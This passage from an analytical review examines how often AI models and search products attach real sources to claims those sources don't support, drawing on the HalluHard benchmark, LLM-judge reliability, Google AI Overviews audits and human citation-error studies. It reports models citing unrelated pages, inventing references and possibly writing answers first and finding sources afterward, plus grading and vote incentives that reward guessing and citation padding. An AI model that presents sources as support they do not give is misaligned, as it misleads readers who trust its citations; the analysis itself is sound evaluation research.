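In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues tested how models handle rare or invented facts, using 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Two groups covered real artworks from local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Two more used the same question templates for invented artworks and papers. The other three covered obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science. One of the questions about papers was a request for the DOI, a permanent identifier, of a real paper on blood plasma donors that has six citations. Another was who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", an invented paper.

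The models declined to answer more often when asked about invented items than about niche ones, where they more often gave unfounded answers. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title doesn't appear in the training data, so the model can detect that it has no information, while a niche title appears just enough to prompt a guess. The result fits that explanation, but the experiment did not measure what was in the training data.

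The experiment supports the idea that partial familiarity is riskier than none, but it did not test whether partial familiarity leads models with search to misreport a source's content. Its question templates for research papers cover authors, affiliations, year, DOI and journal, which a search can usually supply. None of them covers what a paper found.

Mistakes can also carry over from earlier in a conversation. In the three citation domains, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own errors. They counted how many incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later in the research conversations:

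| Model | Incorrect references in first answers | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Across all seven, models repeated 137 of 1,860 incorrect references, or about 7%. The cause is uncertain. A model might copy the reference from its earlier answer, or it might generate the same error independently. Correcting the first answer before asking the next question could distinguish these explanations. The follow-up questions may also be more specific and therefore harder, which would raise the error rate without any copying.

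None of the seven entries is labelled as using web search, and the count covers only faulty references. A model with search could repeat a false description of a real paper in the same way, but these data don't measure how often that happens.

### Rewards for guessing and for citing

Training may encourage models to fill in missing information when they could leave it out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, discussing first how models learn from text and then how developers later refine and grade them.

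The part about learning compares writing a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do the simpler task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. From this, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on how often the model writes something wrong:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − *δ*

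Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Most facts of interest have many more wrong answers than right ones, and *δ* is normally small after initial training. Both corrections are therefore small. The limit matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training.

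A model probably can't reliably recall a detail that appears only in the body of one paper. Search should help by letting the model read the detail, but only if the model reaches the passage that contains it.

Grading also discourages the model from admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would be better. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They add that such grading "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer".

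The mathematics shows what these scoring rules reward, but not that they caused the errors in HalluHard. Showing that would require training otherwise identical models under different rules. The argument is also about false answers, but a model can give a true answer and still misreport its source.

Users may reward citations whether or not they support the answer's claims. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let people compare answers from two anonymous models with web search and vote for the better one. Across more than 12,000 votes collected between March and May 2025, answers with more citations tended to win.

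For about 800 conversations, an automatic system also checked whether each cited page supported its claim. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, where a positive value means a better chance of winning. The number of irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient, 0.27. Many of the irrelevant citations resemble those in HalluHard. Miroyan and colleagues describe invented connections, loosely related sources and inferences that differ subtly from the page's content.

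If developers train models on votes like these, the models could plausibly learn to add citations without learning to check them, but this is untested. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and answers with many citations may have won for other reasons. They also did not train any model on the votes.

HalluHard's citation instructions may also lead models to cite pages that don't support their claims. When a model has only partly learned a fact in training and its search finds no page supporting it, the model can omit the fact, state that it found no source, or cite the most closely related page it found. Running the same questions without the instructions would show how often they cause models to cite a related page instead.

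## How reliable are HalluHard's verdicts on content?

HalluHard's content failure rates come from an automatic judge, which can misread a source just as the tested models can. If the judge often rejected claims that their sources do support, models would look worse at reporting sources than they are. Fan and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on research questions and legal cases. They report no such comparison for medical guidelines or coding.

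### Agreement with human readers

For the research questions, two postgraduate students independently picked out and labelled the cited claims in ten answers, which took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The automatic extractor found 128 claims in the same answers, including all 120 that both students had found. Fan and colleagues judged that seven of the other eight were valid claims that one or both students had missed, and that one was a mistake. Extraction therefore seems to be a minor source of error.

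The verdicts were less consistent. Fan and colleagues also tested SAFE and an OpenAI model that runs its own web searches:

| Comparison | Agreement on reference | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI search judge with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

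HalluHard's judge came closest to the students on content, at about a third of the cost of the OpenAI judge. The paper doesn't give the counts behind these percentages, but all eight fit a set of 107 claims in which the students agreed on 100 reference labels and 99 content labels, with the consensus containing only the labels they agreed on. It's unclear why the set would have fewer than 120 claims. HalluHard's judge would then have matched 87 of the 99 content labels, the OpenAI judge 84 and SAFE 81, so its lead would be only three claims, which could easily be luck.

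If this reconstruction is right, the 87.9% also excludes the eight claims on which the students disagreed, which were probably among the hardest. The judge can agree with only one student on each of those, so its average agreement with a single student would be 91 out of 107, or 85%. That figure is fairer to compare with 92.5%.

There is better evidence that reading full documents helps. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that retrieves documents and queries them in detail. The checker was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on claims from AI-written research reports.

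Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is when most claims have the same label. Without search, 83.9% of Claude Opus 4.5's research claims failed the content check. On answers like those, a judge that rejected every claim would be right about 84% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Fan and colleagues don't report kappa, nor do they say what share of claims the students rejected or which models wrote the ten answers.

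For the legal cases, one person with internet access reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% on reference and 86% on content. The reviewer knew each verdict before deciding, which may have raised agreement. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), human assessors graded whether passages fully, partly or not at all supported the sentences citing them. They matched GPT-4o's grade in 56% of cases when they couldn't see it and in 72% when they could. The two groups of cases covered different topics, so seeing the grade may not explain the whole increase.

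Seeing a machine's reasoning can also make people more accurate. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those they gave to experts with PhD-level training. The experts judged 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly when working alone, and 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence from increasingly capable AI systems. So HalluHard's legal reviewer may have deferred to the judge, or may have caught details that an unaided reader would miss.

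Other checks of model judges on legal tasks also gave mixed results. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, a model judge and an expert reached a kappa of 0.82. In *L-MARS* (2025), two model judges from different companies reached 0.68 with each other, though two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. A blinded human check of 65 claims in that study fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

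### Where a paraphrase becomes an addition

The students disagreed about content mostly because one wanted the claim's specific terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. The judge disagreed with people for a similar reason, and could be too strict or too lenient.

The judge was stricter than the students about a claim citing Carol Dweck's 2006 book on the growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their abilities. The claim gave advice on teaching physics and included sample questions for a teacher to ask, such as "Can you draw a diagram?" Dweck does argue that struggle can be an opportunity to learn, but the judge rejected the claim because the sample questions are not in her book. The OpenAI judge agreed with the students, accepting the questions as illustrations of Dweck's advice.

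The judge's verdict here fits HalluHard's written rules, which require support for every part of a claim, better than the students' does. So at least one of the judge's 12 or so apparent errors may have arisen because the students were more lenient than the benchmark's definition.

HalluHard's judge was more lenient than the legal reviewer about a trademark citation. US law gives less protection to names that describe a product than to names that only suggest something about it. In the *Zatarain's* case, the court treated "Fish-Fri" as descriptive despite its playful spelling. A model cited the decision as the source of a general rule about when puns and double meanings count as descriptive. The judge accepted this, but the reviewer objected that the court had stated no such rule.

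*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers that quote medical guidelines, offers a useful distinction for these cases. Its judge must decide whether a faulty claim overstates a point in the quotation or adds one that isn't there. The physics questions are an addition, while the rule about puns overstates a narrower point.

The claim about leptoquarks, which SAFE rejected based only on snippets, does neither. It names specific particle types and how they could affect a rare decay, but the cited review discusses the same effects, so a very specific claim can still be a faithful paraphrase. Such missing context explained about half of the cases in which HalluHard's judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong. The rest came from differences in how strictly each treated wording.

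A sensible rule would accept new wording when the source makes the same assertion, and reject a new example, a new number or a broader scope unless the sentence presents it as the model's own. The model could have fixed the Dweck claim by putting the citation before the sample questions.

Disputes about references can also affect the content rate, because a reference failure automatically counts as a content failure. Following a strict rule, the judge rejected the citation that gave an article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, while the human reviewer accepted it. In a legal example, the judge found the right court opinion but wrongly rejected the citation because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers, which the human reviewer confirmed were correct. Neither rejection shows whether the source supported the claim.

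### Correcting for the judge's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a rate when the judge's errors are known. Applied to failures, the reasoning is simple. The judge's rejections include most of the unsupported claims, plus some supported claims that it rejects by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − *m*) + (1 − true rate) × *r*

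Here *m* is the share of unsupported claims that the judge misses, and *r* is the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects. Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate − *r*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *r*).

Suppose, for example, that both error rates equal 12.1%, the rate at which the judge disagreed with the students. The formula becomes (observed rate − 0.121) ÷ 0.758. This correction lowers Claude Opus 4.5's content failure rate on research questions with search from 29.5% to about 23%, and raises GPT-5.2's from 51.6% to about 52%. GPT-5.2's rate barely changes because the two kinds of error almost cancel out near 50%.

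The real errors may be lopsided. Fan and colleagues describe the judge as sometimes too strict and sometimes not strict enough, but they don't report how many errors went each way. If 12.1% of all verdicts were wrong, the true rates could lie anywhere between the last two rows of this table:

| Assumption | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge makes no errors | 29.5% | 51.6% |
| It misjudges 12.1% of supported claims and 12.1% of unsupported ones | 23.0% | 52.1% |
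| Every error is a wrong rejection | 17.4% | 39.5% |
| Every error is a wrong acceptance | 41.6% | 63.7% |

Even in the third row, content failure rates are well above the reference failure rates of 7.0% for Claude and 6.4% for GPT-5.2. For Claude's content failure rate to be as low as 7.0%, about three-quarters of the judge's rejections would have to be wrong. That is 22.5% of all verdicts, almost twice the error rate in the student comparison. For GPT-5.2's content failure rate to be as low as 6.4%, 45.2% of all verdicts would have to be wrong. The finding that content failures outnumber reference failures is therefore much more certain than either model's exact content failure rate.

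The error rate is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues provide a margin of error that accounts for the size of the human-labelled sample. If the students labelled 99 claims, half of them supported, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way for Claude's corrected rate of 23%, and about 9 for GPT-5.2's 52%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels, so judging thousands more claims automatically would hardly reduce it.

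Applying the same correction to both models could also mislead. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges separated right from wrong answers by two models. The score is 1 − *m* − *r*, the denominator of the fraction above, and would be 0.758 in the illustration. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.181 on answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.528 on answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Fiedler also found a case in which a shared correction confidently favoured the wrong model.

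HalluHard's judge could have a similar problem, because Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Papers are longer and harder to search, so the judge may wrongly reject more of GPT-5.2's claims. Part of the difference between the models could then come from the judge's errors. Testing this would require human labels for both models' web search answers.

### What other studies show about citation judges

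The closest evidence suggests that HalluHard's judge may be too strict. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* tested eight models as judges, including GPT-5-mini, the model behind HalluHard's judge. The researchers introduced errors into about 60% of the claims in a long report. The judges caught at least 86% of even the subtlest errors, such as partly true statements. Their main weakness was rejecting claims that the source did support, at rates from 18.3% to 47.0%.

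The published scores imply that GPT-5-mini rejected about a third of the supported claims and accepted about 5% of the unsupported ones. This can't be true on HalluHard, because a judge with these error rates would report a failure rate of at least 33% for any model, and Claude's was 29.5%. HalluHard gives GPT-5-mini different instructions and evidence, so its errors there may differ in direction as well as size.

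GPT-4o erred in the other direction, by being too lenient. Thakur and colleagues compared 6,742 of its grades with those that human assessors gave from scratch. Under HalluHard's rule that partial support counts as a failure, the assessors would have failed 59.2% of the citations and GPT-4o 53.9%.

The human grades contained errors too. Another person re-examined 537 disputed cases and sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessors. Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some seemed to rely on what they already knew. The two students in HalluHard's validation could have made similar mistakes, so the judge isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with them.

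The choice of judge can change the result severalfold. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. Three checkers that were compared more closely mostly agreed on which citations had support, but when one flagged a citation as unsupported, another accepted it 60–80% of the time. Much of the increase under stricter checkers came from rejecting good citations. On a separate set of human-labelled claims, the strictest checker recognised only a quarter of the supported ones.

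HalluHard's rates are hard to compare with those of a benchmark that uses another judge. Comparing models within HalluHard is safer because they all have the same judge, though it may make different errors on different models' answers.

Verdicts also depend on how much of the source the judge receives. Goo and colleagues found that showing a checker only the beginning of a passage inflated the unsupported rate severalfold. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), an automatic scorer received only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. In one sample of 50 claims, it rejected 14 that both human annotators accepted. All 14 passages were longer than the limit, and in 13 of them, some of the claim's key terms appeared only after the cutoff.

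HalluHard's judge should make this mistake less often because its extracts are longer and chosen for relevance. It may still reject a supported claim when the extract omits the supporting passage, and this risk is probably greatest for long research papers.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge would give slightly different rates for a different sample of claims. With 1,500 independent claims, HalluHard's maximum for each model in each citation domain, the 95% margin for Claude's rate is

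1.96 × √(0.295 × 0.705 ÷ 1,500) = 0.023,

or about 2.3 percentage points either way. For GPT-5.2, it is about 2.5 points.

The claims aren't independent, though. Up to 15 come from the same conversation, where they share a topic and often cite the same sources. If the model gets one paper wrong, several claims may fail together, so 15 claims from one conversation provide less information than 15 from separate conversations.

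The usual adjustment multiplies the margin by √(1 + 14*ρ*), where *ρ* measures how similar the verdicts within a conversation are. At *ρ* = 0.1, Claude's margin grows to 3.6 points. At *ρ* = 1, every claim in a conversation has the same verdict, and the margin is 8.9 points, as if there were only 100 claims. Fan and colleagues don't report *ρ*. They could avoid estimating it by repeatedly resampling whole conversations and recalculating the rate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole papers in this way and also allows for errors by its automatic judge.

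The 22-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 is too large for sampling error to explain, because even at *ρ* = 1 the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points.

### Objections to the benchmark

In July 2026, the AI researcher Florian Brand argued that only HalluHard's results with search matter and that models aren't given ordinary tools for its coding questions. HalluHard co-author Maksym Andriushchenko replied that models cannot search for every statement. He also acknowledged that some of the content verdicts should be less ambiguous.

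Brand's first objection leaves only two of the 17 entries in the main results as relevant evidence, but the finding about content comes from those two, so the objection doesn't weaken it. Andriushchenko's reply is a good reason to keep the other entries, since even a model with search may write some sentences from memory, and the results without search show how risky that is.

The objection about coding is stronger. A coding assistant that can run its code would often discover an invented package from the error message, so HalluHard may overstate how many such mistakes reach users. But the coding results don't affect the content failure rates, and removing them would raise the average hallucination rates of the models with search, from 30.2% to 30.6% for Claude and from 38.2% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2.

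Andriushchenko's concession matters most for content. Adding a grade for partial support may not solve the problem, because Thakur and colleagues found that people and GPT-4o disagreed mainly over partial support. It would be more useful for the judge to record which part of a claim failed and whether the model contradicted, overstated or added to the source. Readers who consider additions like Dweck's sample questions harmless could then recalculate the rate without counting them as failures.

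## Do other studies find real sources attached to unsupported claims?

In 2023, human annotators found that AI search engines often cited real sources that didn't support their claims. Later studies found the same problem in medical answers, legal research tools, Google's search summaries and Wikipedia articles. The failure rates range from 11% to more than two-thirds, in large part because the researchers counted different things.

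### An early audit of AI search engines

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, four products that answered questions with inline citations. In February and March 2023, the researchers put 1,450 queries to each product, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. They also submitted new posts from a Reddit forum before any search engine could index them.

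A team of 34 human annotators compared the answers with the cited pages, using Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" standard. Liu and colleagues calculated two rates from their labels:

- *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. The average was 51.5%. A sentence without a citation counts as a failure.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their own sentence. The average was 74.5%.

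Precision is closer to HalluHard's content check, which also ignores sentences without a citation. It is slightly less strict, because it counts both pages when each supports half of a sentence and together they support all of it. For example, a sentence about cycling cites one page for better heart health and another for lower cholesterol.

One answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The answer cited a real NASA page, but that page announced the first exoplanet whose existence researchers had confirmed with Webb, which is different from taking the first picture of one. Like the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, the statement is on the right topic but goes slightly beyond its source.

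None of the audit's measures separates invented pages from real pages that lack the claim. Most of the failed citations probably led to real pages, since these products wrote their answers from search results.

Liu and colleagues also found that answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. They suspect this is because some products copied closely from the pages they cited. Copied text is supported by its source almost by definition, but it often doesn't answer the question.

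### Medical answers and legal research tools

In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Wu and colleagues used an automatic pipeline called SourceCheckup to test whether cited sources supported models' answers to medical questions. They ran seven models on 800 questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. Independent assessments by doctors backed up the pipeline's results.

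The legal study *Hallucination-Free?*, which supplied many of HalluHard's questions, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search the companies' own databases of cases and legal guides before answering. The researchers scored the answers by hand, with a separate label, "misgrounded", for answers that cite a source that doesn't support them. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) uses the related term "misgrounding" for citing a real case in support of an invented holding (a holding is the legal point a court decided).

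The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. That range includes both misgrounded and false answers, so it isn't a content failure rate. The upper end happens to match Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate of 33.0% on HalluHard's legal cases, but HalluHard's rate is a share of claims rather than answers, and it would include a true claim with the wrong year in its citation.

### Google's AI Overviews

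AI Overviews are summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the ordinary search results, with links to web pages. Google reports that they have more than two billion users. Three studies from 2026 found very different rates of unsupported claims in AI Overviews.

#### Short factual questions

For the *New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA. It ran the searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. In the second round, about nine in ten overviews gave the right answer, but The Decoder reports that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37% in the first round.

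According to the Miami Herald, an "ungrounded" answer linked to websites that "did not completely support the information they provided". An overview could therefore name the right person, link to a page that confirms the name, and still be ungrounded because of an unsupported detail about that person's career. At 91% accuracy, about 51% of all overviews were correct but ungrounded, and about 40% were correct and fully supported.

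Oumi's comparison is valuable because it used the same questions for two versions of the same product. Accuracy improved in the second round, but support became worse. The two support percentages describe different sets of answers, though, because the second round had more correct ones. Google objects that the study has "serious holes".

#### Trending searches

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims. They entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, about half of them on sport, and 7,583 produced an overview. The language model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning then split the overviews into claims and compared 98,020 of them with the cited pages:

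| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page reports |
| Vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m., a time that a source gives only for the 2025 ceremony |
| Conflicting sources | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024, but one source gives 2023 |
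| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the source describes a loop around it without entering orbit |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival, but no cited page mentions AXS |

The last three rows make up the 11.0%. Most of the failures are additions that no cited page mentions, but about a quarter contradict a page that the overview cites. HalluHard's published rates don't separate the two kinds.

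Xu and colleagues count vague support as support. HalluHard instructs its judge not to infer details, so the judge would probably reject the claim about the Oscars. If every vaguely supported claim failed, the rate would be 15.4%.

The two studies also differ in which pages may support a claim. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages that the overview cited, about eight on average. HalluHard's judge accepts only the source cited for that claim. If an overview cited a page about the Artemis II crew for the mission's launch date, and only a different cited page gave the date, Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported but HalluHard's judge would not.

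Almost all the sources seem to have been real. Xu and colleagues failed to extract text from less than 1% of the pages they tried, so broken or invented links can't explain the 11%.

Some of the failures may come from the method. The researchers didn't collect social media posts or videos, which some overviews cited. If they supported every doubtful claim in those overviews, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages about weather and school closures also change quickly, and the crawler sometimes saved them hours or days after Google had written the overview. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, the cited pages supported only 48% of claims.

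#### Health questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much weaker support. In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations for testing models. They checked the overviews with HallOumi, a classifier from Oumi that also produced the results for the *Times*. It found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could score.

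The classifier, HallOumi, was too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders judged 67% to be supported, while HallOumi accepted 54%. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this and estimated that 56.7% of cited statements had support (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%), which puts the corrected failure rate at about 43%. Oumi's results for the *Times* may also overstate the share of unsupported claims, though the size of the error could differ on SimpleQA questions.

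In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages. Both the human coders and the classifier marked the instruction as unsupported.

A further 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation, which a test like HalluHard would leave unchecked. The overviews had no citations at all for 6.4% of the questions in the lowest risk group and 17.6% of those in the highest.

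#### Why the three results differ

Xu and colleagues' rate looks far lower than Oumi's partly because it is a share of claims rather than overviews. In their study, 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, so 58.1% had at least one unsupported claim. By that measure, their result is close to Oumi's 56%, although the questions and judges were different. Their overviews averaged about 13 claims each, so a modest error rate per claim still affected most overviews.

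Agnoli and colleagues give Oumi's result as 67% supported and don't explain why this differs from the press reports. The 67% may be a share of statements.

The gap between Xu et al. and Agnoli et al. is harder to explain. Both report rates for individual statements, but only 5.2% of claims failed in Xu et al.'s health category. That is about an eighth of Agnoli et al.'s corrected rate for the same product, roughly five months later.

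Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were more complex and that they used a different judge. But complexity made little difference in their own data, where HallOumi found support for 52.2% of statements on the simplest questions and 46.3% on the most complex. Their main conclusions also held when they kept only short, single-turn questions. Even a simple HealthBench question may be harder than a trending search, but I expect the rules for matching statements to pages to matter more. Agnoli and colleagues checked a statement against the pages cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page in the overview. Xu and colleagues' health result also rests on only 74 overviews.

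#### Support and accuracy

Agnoli and colleagues scored each overview for accuracy and completeness against criteria that doctors had written for the question. Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% of the available points compared with 39.2%).

Gemini may write much of its answer from what it learned in training and then find matching pages, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. But the pages might also have been out of date or have given advice that differed from the doctors' criteria. Agnoli and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate these explanations. Comparing Gemini's answers to the same questions with and without search would help.

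Whatever the cause, a correct overview can have poor citations. Accuracy and support also moved in opposite directions between Oumi's two rounds. A reader who checks a few answers and finds them correct therefore can't assume that the links are reliable.

### Academic search tools

Tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit search for academic papers and write an answer from what they find. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, checked 100 references from such tools and found that the tools almost never invent one. He attributes this to their design, in which ordinary software rather than the language model verifies each reference.

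In Tay's assessment, some references still had small errors in the publication details, which the tools had copied from their index of papers, and some real papers did not support the claims that cited them. The sample is too small to give a precise rate. Even if a test found no invented references among 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Research agents that write longer answers also cite real sources for claims those sources don't support. Even the most lenient checker in Goo and colleagues' study found some of these citations in AI-written scientific answers.

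### Wikipedia articles and court filings

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students write Wikipedia articles as coursework, used the AI detector Pangram to find 178 articles that a language model had probably written. Only 7% of them contained invented sources, but more than two-thirds cited a real and apparently relevant source that didn't contain the information attributed to it.

These are shares of articles, so they don't show what proportion of sentences failed. An article also has many citations, so it has many chances to contain an error, but this applies to both kinds of failure, and the gap between them is roughly tenfold. The choice of articles is a weaker point because the detector may have missed AI text that students had edited carefully, and such text may have had better citations.

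The review is useful because the students had a reason to get the articles right and could check the sources before publishing. A student can easily notice an invented source when the link doesn't work or a title search finds nothing, but has to read a real source to catch a sentence it doesn't support.

Some court filings with AI errors misrepresent real cases, and some cite fabricated ones. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about such filings, and it distinguishes between the two errors. Its counts can't show how common either error is, because it includes only errors that a court addressed, and nobody knows how many filings involved AI and contained no error.

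The counts probably also understate misrepresentation. An opposing lawyer can discover an invented case by searching for its name, but to discover a misrepresented one, the lawyer must read the decision and may then have to argue about what it means. Many lawyers also stretched precedents before AI, so it can be unclear whether a model caused the error.

### Newer models rarely invent references

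Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still hold. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if the fitted trend had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect by September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted, and 3 had become stronger.

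The finding that language models often invent references is out of date for the best current models, though some others still invent them. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, write brief literature reviews and searched for each cited work. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invented citations. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the rate of invented references in the best current models as at or near zero.

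The original test measured whether each cited work existed, so a model that cited real papers for claims they don't contain would get a perfect score. The decline is therefore good evidence about invented references, but little evidence about content grounding.

Queen and Zou classify two related errors, invented software packages and hallucinations on niche subjects, as weakened, not expired. Niche subjects are relevant here because half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with few citations.

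Meanwhile, invented references have become more common in published papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University examined papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research. The share of papers with fabricated references was:

| Year | Papers with fabricated references |
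|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The team used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as abbreviated titles. It found that fabrications increased most sharply in mid-2024 and noted that AI writing tools were spreading then.

This is compatible with Queen and Zou's finding. They measured how often a model invents references when asked for a literature review, while Topaz's team measured how often invented references reach print. Invented references can become more common in print even as models invent them less often, if many more authors use AI. Some authors may also use older or cheaper models, and a paper published in 2026 may contain references that a model wrote a year or more earlier.

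### How often human authors misreport their sources

Unsupported claims with real sources were common in academic writing before language models. In their 2015 review of medical journals, Jergas and Baethge combined 28 studies in which people compared statements with the works they cited. About 25% of the quotations contained an error, and about 12% contained a major one. Their 2025 update, which covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, gives lower estimates of about 17% for all errors and 8% for major ones.

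The figure for all errors is more comparable to HalluHard's results, because HalluHard's judge also fails a claim for a small mistake. Jergas and Baethge left out untraceable references, so the comparison also has to leave out HalluHard's claims with failed references. This lowers HalluHard's content failure rates on research questions with web search to about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48% for GPT-5.2.

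Claude's adjusted rate is close to the human estimate from 2015 and above the one from 2025. These rates aren't directly comparable, so they don't show whether Claude reports sources as accurately as a medical researcher. The researchers were writing about their own fields, could choose which points to make and usually had editors and reviewers. HalluHard's questions come from many fields, its claims can contain several assertions, and its judge may be too strict. A fair comparison would give human experts the same questions, search tool and judge.

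The medical reviews show that people make citation errors too, so the right benchmark for models isn't zero errors. They also suggest that human authors, like models with web search, misreport real sources more often than they invent them. Roughly one in six quotations had an error, but in 2023 only one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference, and some of those references may have come from AI. The first figure counts quotations and the second counts papers, but that difference isn't enough to account for such a large gap. People working from real papers seldom invent references, but they do misremember papers, skim them or copy descriptions from other articles.

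### Why the rates can't be ranked

Suppose an answer contains ten factual sentences, and every judge reads perfectly:

- Seven sentences cite a page that fully supports them.
- One cites a page that supports only one of its two assertions. No other page supports the second.
- One cites the wrong page, but another page cited in the answer supports it.
- One has no citation, but one of the cited pages supports it.

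The failure rate depends on the counting rule:

| Counting rule | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard: cited claims, each checked against its own source | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Liu and colleagues, citation recall: all sentences, each checked against its own citations | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues: all separate assertions, checked against every cited page | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| Oumi: whole answers, which need complete support | 1 of 1 | 100% |

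A tenfold difference can therefore arise from one answer without any disagreement about what the pages contain.

The questions differ too. HalluHard's questions were meant to be difficult, whereas Xu and colleagues used whatever people were searching for that day. Oumi's SimpleQA questions have short answers that often appear on a single page, while HealthBench questions can be several paragraphs long and may call for advice that depends on the person's situation.

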